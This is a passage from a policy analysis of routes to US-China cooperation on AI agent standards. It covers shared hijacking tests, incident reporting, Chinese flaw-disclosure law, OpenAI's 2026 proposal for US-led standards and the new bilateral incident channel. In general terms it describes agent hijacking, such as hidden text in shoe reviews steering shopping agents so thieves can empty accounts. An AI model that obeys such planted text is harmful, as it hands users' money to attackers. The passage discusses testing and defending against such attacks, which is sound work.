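Mutual recognition already works for ordinary electrical goods. Under the IEC's CB Scheme, a laboratory in Shenzhen can test a phone charger, and certifiers in the United States and more than 50 other countries can use its report instead of repeating every test. The main international arrangement for recognising IT security certificates, which is based on a standard called the Common Criteria, has about 30 member countries, including the United States but not China.

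The contrast makes sense because every government wants chargers that don't catch fire, and finding a faulty one teaches a tester nothing dangerous, whereas a security tester learns how to break into a product. Hijacking tests for agents resemble both kinds of testing, because theft harms all countries but a thief or a spy could use an effective attack.

The testing bodies would have to agree on a method, and governments or buyers would have to accept the results. Chinese developers could then contribute to the method and sell a tested agent abroad without repeating all the testing. As a cautious first step, an American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same hijacking test on one open-weight model from each country and publish both sets of results. If the results differed, engineers could look for the cause before anyone's sales depended on the test.

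US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help laboratories understand each other. Accepting a rival's certificate is a much bigger step, and such an arrangement could fail as soon as one government disliked a result.

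### A narrow shared baseline

A baseline could cover only proof that a user authorised a purchase, a minimum hijacking test, and a common form for reporting incidents. Developers would draft it and a body such as ISO could publish it. Each country would keep its own rules on political content. This way, Chinese developers could in principle reach all five levels of inclusion, from reading the text to using it in products.

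OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a related effort by the Appia Foundation to make safety practices interoperable across organisations, jurisdictions and the supply chain. CVE, a shared catalogue of software flaws, is an encouraging precedent. The US government has long funded it, yet Huawei and Alibaba are among the companies that can assign CVE numbers to flaws. These numbers let people in different countries be sure they are fixing the same flaw.

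Sharing the details of a flaw is much harder than giving it an identifying number. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

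A Chinese rule that took effect that September requires makers of network products to report flaws to the ministry within two days. It also forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the rule covers AI agents, as it probably does, Alibaba could warn Anthropic about a flaw in Claude but might break the law by telling a confidential international working group. A baseline for incident reports would therefore need to specify what companies may share immediately and what must wait for publication. Otherwise, Chinese members might sign the standard but send reports too vague to use.

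### Work hosted by third countries

Singapore hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026, where engineers from China and the United States could meet without needing visas from each other's governments. A neutral host can make it easier for engineers to attend and contribute technical work. It could also provide a laboratory if both sides trusted the staff.

Hosting standards work in another country doesn't exempt participants from their own countries' laws. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that processors follow, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure foreign members. Alibaba and Huawei joined the work. But in 2023, US lawmakers urged the Commerce Department to restrict American companies' cooperation with China on RISC-V. Likewise, an OpenAI engineer working on a standard in Singapore would still be subject to US export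 rules.

| Route | Who must agree | Level it could reach | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open protocol, then ISO | Maintainers, AAIF and national bodies | Contribution, and a vote through SAC | Two finished texts compete, or the ISO version goes out of date |
| Bridge or double support | The companies that want to connect | Adoption | No recognised identity for foreign agents |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Testers, then governments or buyers | Contribution to methods, and adoption | A government rejects a rival's result |
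| Narrow baseline | Developers and the body that publishes it | All five | Security laws keep reports vague |
| Third-country host | The host and the participants | Attendance and contribution | Nobody has to adopt the result |

These routes can be combined. For example, a group could meet in Singapore, draft a test for agent hijacking and submit it to ISO. Bridges are the fastest to build, but the narrow baseline does more to address the lack of trust.

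### OpenAI's proposal for US-led standards

On September 21, 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, in which the United States would lead other countries in developing standards for the most advanced models. The plan gives particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

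The standards could cover three areas:

- How to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and how much research a company's AI systems do on their own.
- Human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by people.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, using common severity levels.

OpenAI doesn't want these standards to act as licences or to require government approval of a model before release. Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover both test settings and real-world use (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*). Covering test settings matters for agents because OpenAI's models were still in testing when they were involved in the July security breach at Hugging Face. The proposal would help much less with the shoe purchase,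 since none of its three areas covers how an agent proves who sent it.

OpenAI's position on including China has varied. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported a US-led body with China as a member and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By August, in *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI was describing common standards as something democracies were discussing. The September proposal says the standards shouldn't favour particular countries and calls for consulting developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese. It names ten countries, but China isn't one of them.

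The comparison with the atomic agency also makes the September plan sound stricter than it is. That agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, whereas OpenAI's standards would leave enforcement to each government. The looser design might suit Beijing better, as it wouldn't have to admit foreign inspectors. But a Chinese developer could be asked to follow measurements written by CAISI, which it has good reason to distrust, without having a clear role in choosing them.

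OpenAI's case for American leadership won't help to persuade Beijing. eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the United States is well placed to lead because its industry is at the technical frontier, and that acting now will decide whether the country shapes the global framework. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a US-led global regulator. Gizmodo raised the obvious objection within hours, asking whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards, in an article excerpted in ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

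U.S. support is uncertain too. Trump told the UN on September 22 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for cooperation. The White House could still accept voluntary standards, but it would have to let other countries influence the text.

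Adding a Chinese institute to the network would be a practical improvement. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. If the association helped write the severity levels, Chinese developers would have a much better reason to use them.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments had been moving towards their own talks on AI safety since May, when they agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold a new round. Former US officials argued that such talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

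A near miss may have added urgency to US-China talks on AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary on a Chinese business site, recounts a CNN report published on September 18. According to CNN, a US military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting assessment wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for talks that included AI. Neither government has linked the two events, so the timing may be a coincidence.

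After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The two terms probably mean the same thing here, but officials will still have to decide whether the definition of an incident covers ordinary shopping agents.

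CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left technology competition unresolved, and Huxiu reports that the US trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda. Leaving out export controls, the hardest dispute, probably made an agreement possible, but the dialogue therefore does nothing about the rules that limit private security work with Huawei.

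Most details of the incident channel were still unsettled in late September. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement was over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. Bessent was leading for the United States, but China hadn't clearly said who would respond on its side. The public announcements also don't specify how quickly a government must report an incident or whether it must include technical details.

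The channel is therefore not a technical standard. It doesn't define a message format for agents or a test for developers to pass, and it doesn't give Moonshot or Alibaba a vote. If hidden text in shoe reviews let thieves empty customers' accounts in both countries, the channel might let officials warn each other, but every developer would still need its own way to receive the warning and check whether its agents were vulnerable.

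A shared severity scale could connect the two kinds of work. If developers already classified incidents in the same way, the governments could agree to report everything above a certain level. That would help with a wave of hijacked shopping agents, but less with a mistake like the one about the cargo ship, which a military would want to keep secret however severe it was.

Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to discuss testing and ways to keep human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. It is unclear whether the talks settled the reporting threshold or produced a working channel. The presidents are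 due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
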